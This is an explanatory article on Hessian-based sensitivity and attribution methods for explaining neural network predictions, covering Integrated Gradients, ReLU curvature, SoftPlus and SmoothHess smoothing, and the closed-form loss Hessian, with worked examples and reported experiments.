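# Second-order (Hessian-based) sensitivity for explaining neural network predictions

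## Gradients, Hessians and what it means to explain a prediction

Second-order sensitivity analysis is a group of methods for explaining a neural network's prediction for a particular input. More common methods use the gradient, which is the vector of first derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs. The gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel or word. Second-order methods add the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which shows how the gradient changes as the input changes, and therefore which inputs act jointly. Whether adding the Hessian improves an explanation depends on the network and on what the explanation is for.

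We can treat the network as a function f that takes an input x = (x1, …, xd) and returns one number. The x's are pixel intensities in an image classifier and the coordinates of the vectors that represent words in a language model. Most networks return many numbers, one per class or per possible next word, so the analyst has to pick one to explain. Analysts usually pick the logit, which is the score of a class before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried both the logit and the probability when they generated images that maximise a class's output. They kept the logit because an optimiser can raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes.

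### The gradient and the saliency map

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes with xi when the other inputs are held fixed.

Simonyan and colleagues displayed this list as an image. They started from a linear model, whose score is wᵀx + b, and in which the size of a weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient. Their saliency map therefore shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the three channels). Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

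### Sensitivity and attribution

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) distinguishes sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes with an input, from attribution, the input's share of the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Sensitivity and attribution therefore rank the two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct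 because they measure different things.

The same gap exists for images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a derivative identifies which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, but not what in the picture already indicates a car.

An attribution compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or masked text. The simplest attribution, gradient times input, uses a baseline of zero and multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, as in the investment example. It is exact for a linear model, but it gives any feature at its baseline value a score of zero, whatever that feature's role in the prediction. With a black baseline, for example, the black pixels of a black object all score zero.

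Gradient times input also fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1. At x = 2, though, the function is flat, the derivative is zero, and the only feature in the model gets no credit for the change. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

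IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xi at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature receives the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. The method needs more gradient evaluations, reportedly between 20 and 300, and its scores depend on the baseline.

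That dependence is typical of the field. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every one requires choosing a reference, a path or a way of removing a feature, and so rests on assumptions. These choices have large effects in practice. In an earlier comparison they cite, which covered six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

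### The Hessian and the Taylor expansion

Integrated Gradients copes with a changing gradient by sampling it at many points. The Hessian measures the change directly, at one point. It is the d × d matrix H whose entry Hij is the second derivative ∂²f/∂xi∂xj, and it enters through the second-order Taylor expansion, which predicts the output after a displacement δ:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

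The last term expands to ½ Σi Hii δi² + Σi<j Hij δi δj. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) separates these two sums because they raise different problems for an attribution.

A diagonal entry Hii shows how the slope for feature i changes as feature i changes. If the entry is negative and the slope is positive, the slope is flattening out, and the next unit of that feature will add less to the prediction than the last one did. This effect involves only one feature, so it doesn't have to be divided among several.

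An off-diagonal entry Hij is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. If it is not zero, the effect of changing both features together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. This difference is an interaction, and the credit for it belongs to the pair. If every off-diagonal entry is zero at every input, the function is a sum of one-feature functions and has no interactions.

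The expansion assumes that second derivatives exist and carry information. In networks that use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), the Hessian of a logit is zero almost everywhere, so methods have to work around this by smoothing. The Hessian's size is also a practical obstacle, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs and its Hessian has more than 22 billion entries.

### A worked example: the product of two inputs

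The function f = x1·x2 equals 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the difference to explain is 6. The derivative with respect to x1 is x2, and the derivative with respect to x2 is x1, so the gradient at the input is (3, 2). The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it at every input. The function therefore has no curvature along either feature alone, and all its curvature comes from the interaction between the two.

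| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | (a rate, not a share) |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Setting one input to zero at a time | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Gradient times input hands out 12 units where there are only 6. The reason is that each slope already contains the other feature at its full value, so the joint effect enters twice, once under each name. The Taylor expansion puts a number on the excess. Going from the input back to the baseline means a displacement of −x, and the expansion becomes

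f(0) = f(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀx + ½ xᵀHx, that is, 0 = 6 − 12 + 6.

Rearranging the expansion gives f(x) − f(0) as gradient times input minus half of xᵀHx, or 12 − 6 = 6. The correction is exact here because f is quadratic. In a real network, terms of third and higher order remain, so a second-order correction over a long distance is not guaranteed to bring the total closer to the true difference. The expansion also doesn't determine how to divide the correction between x1 and x2. Integrated Gradients splits the effect of this pair equally, and other methods use other rules.

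The contrast is sharper at the origin, where the gradient is (0, 0) and a saliency map would be blank. Changing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, but moving both to (2, 3) raises it to 6. The term ½ xᵀHx accounts for the entire increase, so only the Hessian shows that the inputs matter.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) bounds how far an attribution can differ from gradient times input for a wide class of methods. These methods satisfy completeness, give nothing to a feature that never affects the output, and attribute a sum of models by adding the attributions of each model. For a smooth function, any such method equals the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus the attribution of a remainder built from the Hessian. In the example, the remainder contributes −3 to each feature, which changes (6, 6) to the (3,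 3) given by Integrated Gradients. If inputs are scaled between 0 and 1 and the attribution varies smoothly with the model, the size of this remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where M is the largest curvature of f over the input range, d is the number of features and L is a constant of the method. If the function is linear, M is zero and all these methods coincide. For images, the factor d makes the bound weak unless the curvature is very small, but the bound still shows that the methods differ because of curvature.

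### Second derivatives before saliency maps: pruning

Researchers used second derivatives to rate importance before the saliency map existed, and they applied them first to weights rather than inputs. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) shrinks a trained network by deleting its least important connections. It defines the saliency of a weight as the change in training error that deleting it would cause. Testing every deletion would have taken too long, so the method estimates the change from a Taylor expansion of the error with respect to the weights.

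Optimal Brain Damage simplifies the Taylor expansion of the error with three assumptions. The first is that training has converged to a minimum of the error, where the gradient is zero, so the first-order term drops out, as it does for x1·x2 at the origin. The second is that the error is roughly quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms. The third is that the off-diagonal entries of the weight Hessian can be ignored. There were some 6.5 million of these in the paper's network of about 2,600 parameters. A weight u with diagonal entry h then has a saliency of h·u²/2. Computing all the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

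On a network that classified handwritten zip-code digits, deleting parameters by this score raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. The predicted error matched the actual error until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that the two diverged, partly because the neglected off-diagonal terms became more important. With retraining, they could remove about 60% of the parameters and keep almost the same performance.

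Hassibi and Stork (1992) soon criticised the diagonal shortcut in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. They kept all the second derivatives and reported that the earlier method often removed the wrong weights. The running example shows the same problem, since a score built from the diagonal alone would be zero for both inputs of x1·x2. The word "saliency" changed its meaning when it was later applied to pixels instead of weights. Le Cun and colleagues used it for the estimated effect of a removal, which is close to an attribution, while a saliency map of an image shows a sensitivity.

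### What the input Hessian is for

Researchers explaining predictions now use the input Hessian to correct the scores of single features, find interactions between features, and show how quickly an explanation changes for nearby inputs.

Correction is the step from 12 to 6 above, or giving credit to a feature whose gradient happens to be zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) applies the idea to language models that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It argues that first-order scores miss influence where the model responds very nonlinearly, and it combines a second-order term with two other signals, one of them based on how information flows through the model.

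The case for scoring interactions separately is that single-feature scores cannot always account for the effect of removing several features together. Ancona and colleagues require that the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output when that group is removed. They prove that the standard methods can meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. The product x1·x2 shows why. If it equals 6 and removing a feature means setting it to zero, then removing x1, x2 or both lowers the output by 6. Each feature would need a score of 6, but the two scores would also have to sum to 6, which is impossible. Adding a third score of −6 for the pair gives the correct total.

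In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) introduce Integrated Hessians, which extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) derives the same formulas by applying an attribution method twice, much as differentiating twice gives a second derivative. Pairs of pixels are seldom meaningful in image classifiers, so *H-Sets* (2026) uses the Hessian to find larger groups of interacting pixels.

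The Hessian also measures how fragile a gradient explanation is. If the input moves by a small δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, so large curvature makes the gradient fragile. At (2, 3), raising x2 by one unit changes the gradient from (3, 2) to (4, 2). An explanation based on the gradient changes too, even if a reader would regard the two inputs as practically the same. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links this fragility to training through a theorem that bounds curvature with respect to the inputs by curvature with respect to the weights.

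### Faithfulness and how to test it

These scores are of limited interest if they only look good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

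Heat maps in particular rely on what has been called the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. This amounts to assuming that the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero.

Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a large network, so tests of faithfulness usually change the input and measure how the output changes. The deletion test in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class. A steep fall, which gives a small area under the curve, counts in favour of the explanation. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

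Like a baseline, removal needs a definition. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to a constant value, but insert them into a blurred copy of the image. They use the blurred copy because, on a plain canvas, the classifier can label an oval patch of pixels a balloon whatever it contains.

Samek and colleagues had earlier summarised a deletion test in one number, the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k removals and L for the number of removals,

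AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · average over images of Σk [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L.

A higher AOPC is better. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), removing either input first takes the output from 6 to 0, so the AOPC is (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4 in either order. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot distinguish attributions that sum to 12 from attributions that sum to 6. Other tests do use the values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A good result on one measure is therefore not enough to establish that an explanation is faithful.

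Still, the early results support the distinction between sensitivity and attribution. Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares of each image, about 16% of its area, with random values. Gradient-based sensitivity maps performed worst of the three methods they compared, and on one collection they did worse than a random ranking. The best method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which the same researchers had helped to invent. It distributes the output score backward through the network. Ancona and colleagues later proved that one common version of it is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. Some of the gap may therefore come from multiplying by the input, which requires no second derivatives.

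## Why the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero, and how smoothing gets round it

Many image classifiers, including the ResNet and VGG families, use only the ReLU activation, so the Hessian of their logits is zero almost everywhere, even when the input features interact strongly. Anyone who wants second-order scores for such a network has to explain either a different output, such as a probability, or a smoothed version of the network.

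### Why the logits are piecewise linear

Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs its sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A small enough change to the input doesn't alter which neurons are on, and while the same neurons stay on, the network is a chain of linear steps. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) writes the logits at a given input as Wᵀx + b, where W and b combine the weights and constants of all the layers.

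The space of possible inputs therefore divides into regions with flat sides, each with its own W and b. Inside a region the gradient is constant, so the Hessian is zero. At the boundary between two regions the gradient jumps and the Hessian doesn't exist. But the boundaries have no volume, so an actual image almost never lies on one.

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs and two neurons:

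g(x) = ReLU((x1 + x2)/√2) + ReLU((x1 − x2)/√2)

At the input (2, 1) both neurons are on, the x2 terms cancel, and the gradient is (1.41, 0). At (1, 2) only the first neuron is on, and the gradient is (0.71, 0.71). Whether x2 matters depends on whether x1 is larger, so the two inputs interact. Yet the Hessian is zero at both points, because between them the gradient changes only on the line x1 = x2. The second derivative of ReLU is a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of one, and evaluating the Hessian at a single input misses that spike.

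### Two sources of curvature

The output under study need not be a logit. Let z(x) be the vector of logits and let h be the function that turns them into the number of interest, such as a probability or a loss. Applying the chain rule twice gives

∇²h(z(x)) = Jᵀ · ∇²h(z) · J + Σk (∂h/∂zk) · ∇²zk(x)

where the rows of J are the gradients of the logits. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part, which is what the Hessian would be if the network were linear near x. The second term is the curvature of the network itself. It adds up the Hessians of the logits, each weighted by how strongly h responds to that logit.

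In a ReLU network the second term vanishes. The Gauss–Newton matrix is usually an approximation to the Hessian, but *Beyond Folklore* (2019) points out that for the loss of a ReLU network, differentiated with respect to the input, the two are equal. What remains depends entirely on h. With two classes, let z be the difference between their logits and p the probability of the first class. The Gauss–Newton part is then h″(z) times the matrix ∇z∇zᵀ, with these values of h″:

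| Output | h″(z) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) | 0 | −0.072 | −0.0097 |
| Log-probability | −p(1 − p) | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.0099 |

For a logit, both parts are zero. For a probability or a log-probability, the Gauss–Newton part remains but shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. With more classes the formulas are longer, but this part still contains only class probabilities and first derivatives, so the loss of a ReLU network has a closed-form Hessian. This part captures the curvature of the softmax function but not how the network combines its inputs.

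### Networks with curvature of their own

Smooth activations keep the second term nonzero. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives its second derivative, which peaks at about 0.80 at z = 0 and falls to about −0.11 at z = ±2. SiLU multiplies z by a sigmoid of z, and its second derivative at zero is 0.5. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) shows the link to ReLU by sharpening GELU with a parameter β. The paper studies curvature in the weights, where the same split applies. As β increases, the second derivative becomes taller and is large only within about 1/β of zero, until in the limit it is ReLU's spike.

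Attention also gives a transformer curvature, even if its activations are ReLU. An attention layer computes a weighted sum of vectors, and both the weights and the vectors depend on the tokens. The sum therefore contains products of quantities that depend on the input, and like x1·x2 these products have non-zero mixed derivatives.

Recent image classifiers are mostly of this smooth kind. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares attribution methods on six of them, and only ResNet101 is piecewise linear throughout. ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, EfficientNet and EVA-02 use SiLU, and MobileNetV4 mixes smooth and piecewise linear parts. The zero Hessian is therefore mainly a problem for ResNet-type convolutional networks and simple fully connected networks.

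### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

A common remedy is to keep the trained weights and replace every ReLU with SoftPlus:

sβ(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

The slope of SoftPlus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at β/4 when z = 0. A larger β makes the bend narrower and sharper, which brings SoftPlus closer to ReLU. The gap between the two functions is largest at z = 0, where SoftPlus exceeds ReLU by log(2)/β, or 0.69 for β = 1 and 0.07 for β = 10.

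Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used the replacement in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* to attack explanations. They altered images slightly so that the explanation changed to match a chosen picture while the network's output stayed about the same. Finding these alterations required differentiating the gradient, which does not work with ReLU. They also found that explanations computed with a β of around 1 were harder to manipulate. Janizek and colleagues make the same replacement before computing Integrated Hessians, while *H-Sets* uses another smooth approximation that gave less noisy explanations.

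Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, switch to SoftPlus only while they compute derivatives of the highest logit, then restore the original activations. They acknowledge that predictions may shift slightly during the analysis, so an analyst should check that the smoothed network still makes the prediction being explained.

The parameter β is hard to interpret. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) show that rescaling the weights and constants turns a SoftPlus network with one β into a network with a different β and identical outputs, so β alone doesn't determine how far the smoothing reaches in the input. The smoothing also acts on each neuron separately, and its effects accumulate from layer to layer in a way that may favour some directions over others. Their upper bound on the size of the Hessian grows in proportion to β, so the size of an interaction score may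 depend heavily on β.

The 2019 paper proves that, for a single neuron, the SoftPlus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient when bell-shaped noise shifts the neuron's input. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but one can average the gradient over noise directly in a network of any depth.

### SmoothHess: smoothing the output instead

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, leave the network unchanged and average its output over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ in every input:

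f̄(x) = E[f(x + δ)]

SmoothHess is the Hessian of f̄. σ is a distance in the input, so it has a direct meaning. The method allows the amount of noise to vary by direction, but the experiments use the same amount in every direction.

The gradient of f̄ is the average of ∇f(x + δ). This average is SmoothGrad, an older method that reduces the noise in saliency maps by averaging them over noisy copies of an image. Averaging Hessians in the same way gives zero however many copies one takes, because each copy lands inside a linear region, where the Hessian is zero. The curvature of f̄ comes from the differences between the gradients at these copies, which an average of Hessians does not capture. One can exchange the derivative and the average once, because f is continuous, but not a second time, because its gradient is not.

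Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian averages, avoids this problem by moving the second derivative from the network to the Gaussian, which is smooth. In the derivation below, q is the density of the noise.

1. Write the gradient of the smoothed network as an integral over all points u: ∇f̄(x) = ∫ ∇f(u) q(u − x) du. The input x now appears only inside q.
2. Differentiate with respect to x. This affects only q, whose derivative is q(u − x) · (u − x)/σ².
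3. Substitute δ = u − x. The Hessian is then ∇²f̄(x) = E[δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ]/σ².
4. Draw n noise vectors, compute one gradient for each, and average the matrices δ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ/σ². A finite sample gives a slightly asymmetric matrix, so average it with its transpose.

Torop and colleagues derive this slightly differently. They move both derivatives to the Gaussian, then move one back to the function. Their proof covers any function whose slope has an upper limit, including the logits, internal neurons and softmax probabilities of a ReLU network.

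The formula is a covariance, so entry (i, j) is positive if the slope for feature j tends to be higher in the copies where the noise has raised feature i. Each entry measures the same thing as an ordinary Hessian entry, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a point. The gradients in step 4 also give SmoothGrad with almost no extra computation. Adding the mirror image −δ of each noise vector can make the estimate converge faster.

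Torop and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough. For a piecewise linear function with d inputs, the error of the estimated matrix (in the spectral norm) is at most ε with probability 1 − γ if

n ≥ (4/ε²) · (C√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²

The constants C and c depend on the network and on the noise. The theorem has two such pairs and takes the larger result. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and for large d the number needed grows in proportion to d. Nobody knows the constants for a real network, so the bound shows how the number of samples grows but not how many to draw. Each term contains δ/σ², whose typical size is 1/σ, so narrow smoothing makes the estimate noisier.

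### The one-dimensional case

For a single ReLU at its hinge, the gradient is 1 when the noise is positive and 0 when it is negative. Step 3 then gives the average of the positive part of the noise divided by σ², which equals 1/(σ√(2π)), or 0.80 when σ = 0.5. Even a single mirrored pair of draws, at +0.5 and −0.5, gives (0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 0)/2 ÷ 0.25 = 1, whereas averaging the second derivatives would give 0 for any number of draws. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) states the general rule that the second derivative of the averaged ReLU equals the density of the noise, while the second derivative of each sample is zero almost everywhere.

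SoftPlus has a second derivative of β/4 at the hinge, so a β of about 3.2 matches the Gaussian there. Away from the hinge the curves differ:

| Second derivative | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU averaged with σ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |
| SoftPlus with β = 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 0.24 | −0.11 |

The conversion in Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 paper, σ = log(2)·√(2π)/β, gives a β of about 3.5 instead, because it matches the two smoothed functions' heights at the hinge, not their curvatures. In every smoothed row, the area under the second derivative is 1 because the slope rises from 0 to 1. Wider smoothing spreads the same bend over a longer distance, so it is weaker at each point.

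### Experiments with SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues first trained a six-layer network on a toy problem with two inputs. The correct output was K·x1·x2, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of the plane. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, the average interaction is 2.5. SmoothHess stayed close to this value for noise variances from about 0.003 to 1. The SoftPlus network's Hessian passed through it only briefly as β varied between 0.1 and 10,000. The experiment confirms that Gaussian noise weights all directions equally and that SoftPlus doesn't. However, no quadrant has an interaction of 2.5, and in one of them the true interaction is −10.

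The main test used three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FMNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). Torop and colleagues trained a five-layer fully connected network for MNIST and FMNIST, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR10. At each image, they approximated the network using a gradient, with or without a Hessian, and compared the approximation with the network's actual output at random points within a given radius. The table shows the mean squared error for the logit of the predicted class.

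| Approximation | MNIST, radius 1 | FMNIST, radius 1 | CIFAR10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR10, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.00098 | 0.12 |

SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius, and again on a larger ResNet101. The search for σ covered only three values, while the search for SoftPlus's β covered more than a hundred. At a radius of 0.25, the best β was 400 for the MNIST logit and 11.5 for the CIFAR10 logit, so the best β for one network is a poor guide to the best β for another.

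Most of the improvement over the plain gradient comes from smoothing the gradient, not from adding a Hessian. On CIFAR10 at radius 1, SmoothGrad cuts the plain gradient's error by a factor of ten, and SmoothHess cuts it by a further factor of four. SmoothHess's error is about half lower than SoftPlus's on CIFAR10, but only a sixth lower on MNIST. The neighbourhoods tested are also small. A radius of 1, spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR10 image, typically changes each value by 0.018. The test therefore shows that SmoothHess describes the network well close to an image, but not that it predicts the effect of deleting a feature.

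In a second test, Torop and colleagues used the approximations to attack the classifier, looking for the change of a given size that would most reduce the probability of the predicted class. With changes of size 0.4 on CIFAR10, the prediction stayed the same for 34% of images when the attack used the plain gradient, 23.5% with the SoftPlus gradient and Hessian, 17% with SmoothGrad, and 15% with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess. The difference between the last two is four images out of 200. At size 1, SmoothGrad alone changed every prediction, while SmoothGrad with SmoothHess left 4.5% unchanged. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network is too complex over an area that large for second-order terms to help.

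They also tried the unsmoothed Hessian, which isn't zero here because the output is a probability. At size 0.4, it lowered the plain gradient's figure only from 34% to 32.5%. In a ReLU network this Hessian has only the Gauss–Newton part, so the useful curvature in this test came from changes in the gradient between regions, which only smoothing captures.

For their real-world case, Torop and colleagues used spirometry, a test in which a patient blows into a device that records the volume of air over time. They trained a convolutional network on 8,721 recordings that the device had flagged for coughing, to predict how much air the patient could expel in one second. In a recording with an early cough, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the plateaus that the cough had left in the curve. In a recording without one, the interactions were weaker and came later. Narrower convolution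 filters gave interactions between closer moments, as expected from how such filters work. These results are plausible, but they come from a few examples with no known correct answer.

SmoothHess needs time and memory in proportion to d², where d is the number of inputs. The spirometry curves have 300 inputs, so their Hessian has 90,000 entries, but full-size photographs have so many inputs that the method becomes slow and needs a lot of memory. As future work, Torop and colleagues propose estimating only the Hessian's leading eigenvectors.

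### Second Glance: training a second network on the gradients

*Second Glance* (Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan, 2024) computes a ReLU network's gradients on its dataset, then smooths them by training a second network to predict them from the inputs. The second network's first derivatives serve as estimates of the ReLU network's second derivatives.

Shahid and colleagues tested this on bank marketing and income data, using five features from each dataset. The second network explained 91% of the variance in the gradients for the bank data and 83% for the income data. To validate the resulting Hessians, they compared the signs of the entries with those of SHAP interaction values, which divide a prediction among pairs of features by a rule from game theory. The signs agreed in 45.4% of cases for the bank data and 50.4% for the income data.

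This result is no better than chance, because two random sets of signs agree on about half of their entries on average. Shahid and colleagues consider it a confirmation, on the grounds that random signs would match in half of the 25 entries with a probability of only 0.01%, but that is roughly the probability that 12 or 13 particular signs all match. The comparison was also indirect, because the SHAP values came from a different model, a set of decision trees.

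The method also has deeper problems. The second network can fit the gradients closely and still have the wrong slopes between the data points, and the method uses those slopes. The width of the smoothing depends on the spacing of the data and on how the second network trains, so the analyst can't set it or read it off. The original network also ends in a sigmoid, so the Hessian of its output already had a nonzero Gauss–Newton part, which the estimates mix with the smoothed curvature of the network.

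### What a smoothed Hessian explains

A smoothed Hessian describes the smoothed function, so its entries depend on the smoothing width σ. For the two-neuron network above, we can calculate SmoothHess exactly. Each neuron contributes a fixed matrix, weighted by the Gaussian density at the distance from the input to that neuron's hinge. At the input (2, 1), the interaction between x1 and x2 is practically zero for σ = 0.1, because both hinges are too far away to matter. It is −0.15 for σ = 0.5, when the noise often crosses the line x1 = x2, and −0.04 for σ = 2, when the smoothing spreads both bends over a wide area. Each value summarises the bends within a different distance of the input, so none of them is the one correct value.

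The smoothing width can also change the sign of an interaction. Torop and colleagues trained a network on data in which two features had an interaction of 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. SmoothHess's estimate at the origin was about 1 for small noise variances and fell towards −5 as the variance rose from 0.1 to 1. So the same two features can appear to reinforce or counteract each other at the same input, depending on the width. An interaction score from a smoothed ReLU network is therefore incomplete without its width, and a sign that holds over several widths is more informative than a single value.

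For SmoothHess, the analyst can choose the width σ of the Gaussian noise to match the size r of the input changes that matter. In high dimensions, almost all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, so setting σ to r/√d samples the network at points about r away from the input. If σ is very small, the result reflects accidental details of the fit, or no bends at all. If σ is very large, many of the noisy inputs no longer resemble the training data.

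How much smoothing distorts an explanation also depends on the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation gap, the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed networks, summed over the data. The paper estimates this gap from how much smoothing reduces the graininess of the gradient map. SmoothGrad lowered the measure of graininess from 0.390 to 0.286 in a ReLU convolutional network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 in a network of the same design trained with smooth activations, and from 0.222 to 0.221 in a vision transformer. These results are for gradients. The Hessian of a ReLU logit differs even more from its smoothed version, because the original is zero and every entry comes from the smoothing.

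Training with a smooth activation avoids the gap, because the Hessian is then computed on the same model that makes the predictions. This isn't an option for a ReLU network already in use, and Mehrpanah and colleagues note that smooth versions typically take longer to train.

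## When the Hessian only repeats the gradient

Explaining a ReLU network's loss instead of a logit avoids the need to smooth the network, because the softmax function gives the loss a nonzero Hessian. Singla, Wallace, Feng and Feizi derived this Hessian exactly in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* and found that it often adds nothing to a saliency map. When the network's prediction is confident and there are many classes, the Hessian has one dominant direction, the same as the gradient's.

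### The loss Hessian in closed form

Near a given input, the logits of a ReLU network with c classes are z = Wᵀx + b, where column wk of W is the gradient of logit k. Let p be the vector of class probabilities and y the one-hot vector for the class being explained. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that class's probability, and applying the chain rule twice gives its Hessian.

1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y.
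2. The gradient with respect to the input is therefore g = W(p − y).
3. In this expression only p changes with x. The derivative of p with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Hessian is therefore H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

The Hessian does not contain the vector y, so it is the same whichever class the analyst explains. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) interprets this matrix as the variance of the logit gradients when one draws a class at random with probabilities p. Entry Hij is positive if the logits that rise fastest with pixel i also tend to rise fastest with pixel j. The Hessian thus compares the candidate classes with one another.

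H has no negative eigenvalues because it is a variance, and few of its eigenvalues are nonzero. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proved that its rank is at most c, and *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the tighter limit of c − 1. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at most 999 of about 150,000 directions have any curvature.

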